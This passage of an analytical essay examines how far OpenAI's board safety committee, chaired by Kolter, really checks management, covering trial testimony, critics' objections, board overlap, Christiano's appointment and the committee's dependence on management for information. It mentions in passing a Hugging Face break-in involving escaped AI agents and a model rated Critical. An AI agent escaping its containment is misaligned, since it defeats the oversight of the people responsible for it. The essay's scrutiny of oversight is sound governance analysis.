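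Fortune (2026) reported another objection, from the scholar Alnoor Ebrahim. He pointed out that neither the nonprofit's mission nor the company's explicitly mentions safety, so "it will be hard to hold their boards accountable for it". The separate rule on safety decisions partly makes up for this because it specifies whose interests directors should put first, but it doesn't specify how much risk humanity should accept for the benefits of a new model.

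The rule also applies only to directors, not to everyone who makes safety decisions. It does not cover a product manager's decision to give testers a week instead of a month, unless that decision reaches the directors.

### What Kolter told the court

Kolter testified in Musk v. Altman on 12 May 2026. According to the trial transcript, which Not For Private Gain quotes, he said the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said its requests for information or more data before its final review had also caused delays many other times, and that nobody had pushed back when the committee used its authority.

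This is the best public evidence that the committee does more than approve what management proposes. Kolter was under oath and describing decisions he had taken part in. But he also had some reason to present his committee as effective, and the passage lacks the details needed to check how much the committee had achieved.

The identities of the two models, the reasons for the requests and the length of the delays are unknown. It is also unclear from Kolter's account whether the requests came before or after the October 2025 agreements, but they came before the Hugging Face break-in and the Astra models, so they cannot be why OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra that September.

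The absence of pushback could mean that executives respect the committee, or that it has asked only for delays they could easily accept. Executives lose little by waiting two days for a missing report. If they waited two months as a competitor launched, that would be much better evidence of who is in charge. A request is also weaker than an order, although a committee that can halt a release may never need to give an order.

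In *Public Good or Private Gain?* (2026), law professor Maroussia Lévesque compared Google, OpenAI and Anthropic and concluded that, despite their different legal structures, all three end up "resolving any tensions in favor of financial interest". Kolter's testimony is some evidence against such a sweeping conclusion, since even a short delay means the company put something ahead of sales. But unless we know what the delays cost, we can't tell whether the committee has ever won an argument when a lot of money was at stake.

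### The critics' case

The Not For Private Gain campaign published its critique in September 2026. The five authors came from two advocacy groups, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and Encode. The campaign had opposed OpenAI's restructuring, but its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) described the final deal as "a substantial improvement" on the company's first proposal. The 2026 critique also counted Kolter's testimony as evidence that OpenAI was keeping its promise about halting releases.

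The critics doubted that the committee was equipped to do its job. Its members are part-time directors, and the critics found no public evidence that the nonprofit had staff dedicated to overseeing the company. The nonprofit announced its first full-time hires only in March 2026, mainly to run its grants and operations, and it still had no chief executive in September.

Taylor had added to this concern at the trial. When a lawyer asked him whether the nonprofit had staff working on AI safety research, he replied that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". The critics thought this ignored the nonprofit's oversight duties. Taylor may have been explaining only where the researchers work, but a committee that depends entirely on the company's researchers will find it hard to check what they tell it.

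When the critics wrote, nine of the nonprofit's ten directors also sat on the company's board, with Kolter the only exception. The nonprofit can dismiss the company's directors, but those nine would have to dismiss themselves or one another. The critics said six of the ten had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Taylor, for instance, runs a company that builds chatbots with OpenAI's models, and two directors appointed in July run banks that are OpenAI customers.

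A customer such as a bank has good reason to want reliable models, so it does not necessarily want a hasty release. The overlap between the two boards is a more serious problem, because the same directors have to approve the company's commercial plans on one board and oversee the committee that might disrupt those plans on the other. California's agreement requires annual training on these separate duties, but training does not remove the conflict of interest.

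The critics also objected that OpenAI had not published the contract that gives the committee its approval right, so outsiders cannot tell which decisions need approval, what happens if the company goes ahead without it, or whether the right would still apply after OpenAI's planned stock-market listing. OpenAI could answer those questions by publishing the contract with sensitive details redacted.

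The critics listed the break-in at Hugging Face first among their warning signs. OpenAI had said the committee would oversee its investigation of the break-in, but had not said whether anyone told the committee about the escaped agents in May, the alert in June or the decision to resume testing in July. The critics rated OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with the rule that directors consider only the mission. That rating goes further than the evidence. The break-in shows that safety practices were inadequate, but not that the directors weighed profits or even knew about the tests.

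### OpenAI's answer and a second independent director

OpenAI does not appear to have published a point-by-point reply. Its general position is that the nonprofit controls the company and that the committee governs safety and security across both. The company had not answered a request for details about how it would protect the nonprofit's independence when CalMatters reported on the restructuring in *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025).

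OpenAI responded to one of the criticisms on 9 September 2026, when the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the safety committee. Christiano led OpenAI's alignment research until 2021, then founded a nonprofit research centre and advised the US government on testing AI models. He can attend the company's board meetings but cannot vote.

His appointment brought the number of directors who sit only on the nonprofit's board to two, about six weeks before the deadline in the agreements. The other nine of the 11 directors still sit on both boards, so the overlap did not shrink. Under California's agreement, one "current" nonprofit director, besides Kolter, was to serve only on the nonprofit's board, which could have meant that an existing director would leave the company's board. Delaware's version requires only two directors who are not on both boards, and OpenAI has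 met that condition. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment published a year after the deal, also counted the requirement as met but called it "the bare minimum".

In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three, and stressed that these estimates were subjective. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, but he joined because he thought OpenAI could still do a lot about it. He can ask management technical questions that a director from banking might not think of, but he has only one vote on the committee and none on the company's board.

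OpenAI has been slower to meet its promise of public reporting. The company must publish a report on its progress toward its mission at least once a year, so the first was due around late October 2026. OpenAI does not appear to have published one by early December. The critics had asked OpenAI to use the report to explain when the committee had delayed a model, what staff the committee had and how it learned of the summer's incidents.

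OpenAI does not appear to have disclosed the committee's part in the Astra decisions either. The Ukrainian site InternetUA, drawing on TechCrunch's reporting, said that the committee had the final say over releases such as Astra and that Kolter had not commented publicly on the recent incidents. If the committee did have the final say, it must at least have allowed GPT-6 Astra to be released on 3 September, two days after OpenAI confirmed the model's Critical rating. It might have approved the release after weeks of detailed review or after seeing only a summary. It is also not known whether the committee demanded that OpenAI withhold GPT-6.1 Astra, supported an executive's decision to do so, or heard about the decision afterwards.

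California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has sued both the company and the nonprofit over the Hugging Face attack. A year earlier, he had relied on the nonprofit to act as a check on the company's safety decisions.

### When management supplies the evidence

Kolter receives whatever safety information the company's directors receive, which helps little if management leaves something out of the papers for both boards. He can ask for more, and he testified that the committee had often done so, but he needs a reason to suspect that more exists. The directors who dismissed Altman in 2023 had also complained of having to rely on management for information.

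Managers can give the committee a false picture without being dishonest. The leaders who restarted testing in July 2026 were unaware of the warning signs from May, so if the committee had questioned them, they could have misinformed it even while answering truthfully.

The committee could stop more dangerous releases, without any new powers, if it had a source of information besides management. Suppose, as an invented example, that 20 of every 100 proposed releases have a serious problem, and management reports 12 of them to the committee, which stops those 12. Eight of the remaining 88 releases, or about 9%, would still have a serious problem. If the committee's own staff found half of the unreported problems, it could stop four more releases, and only four of the remaining 84, or just under 5%, would have a serious problem.

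The committee may already have the authority to get technical help. California's agreement entitles the nonprofit to the staff, models and research it reasonably needs, and the nonprofit's board makes the final decision on what is reasonable. The committee could borrow engineers to read monitoring records or rerun an important test. But those engineers would later return to managers whose work they had criticised, so permanent staff who answered only to the committee would be safer.

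The committee could also hear from testers without their managers present and ask for the testers' unedited comments. An edit like the one to Google's Bard assessment would then be much less likely to hide a reviewer's recommendation. The committee can also get information from outside assessors, and Transluce has agreed to give it complete findings.

Employees will tell the committee less if they are afraid of losing their jobs. About a week after OpenAI fired them, Korbak, Wang and Balesni appealed to the committee and two other bodies in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They wrote that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak and unsure how they could work with outside safety groups. They asked OpenAI to set out clear rules and keep its promise to admit independent evaluators. All three had an interest in defending themselves, and their letter does not prove how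 widespread the fear is. But they are the kind of employees the committee most needs to hear from, because two of them had worked on the Hugging Face investigation and Wang had helped lead the safety case programme.

Two law professors, Fan and Nguyen, have proposed that corporate law require AI startups to have a board-level safety committee. A legal requirement would make the committee harder to abolish when it became inconvenient, but would do little to improve its decisions unless the law also guaranteed the committee its own staff and direct access to the people running the tests.

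Christiano wrote that the world should judge OpenAI by "externally verifiable behavior and results". Outsiders cannot yet judge his committee that way, but OpenAI could help by publishing the date, general reason and outcome each time the committee asks for a delay. It could do this after the release, without revealing how to misuse the model or how its security works.
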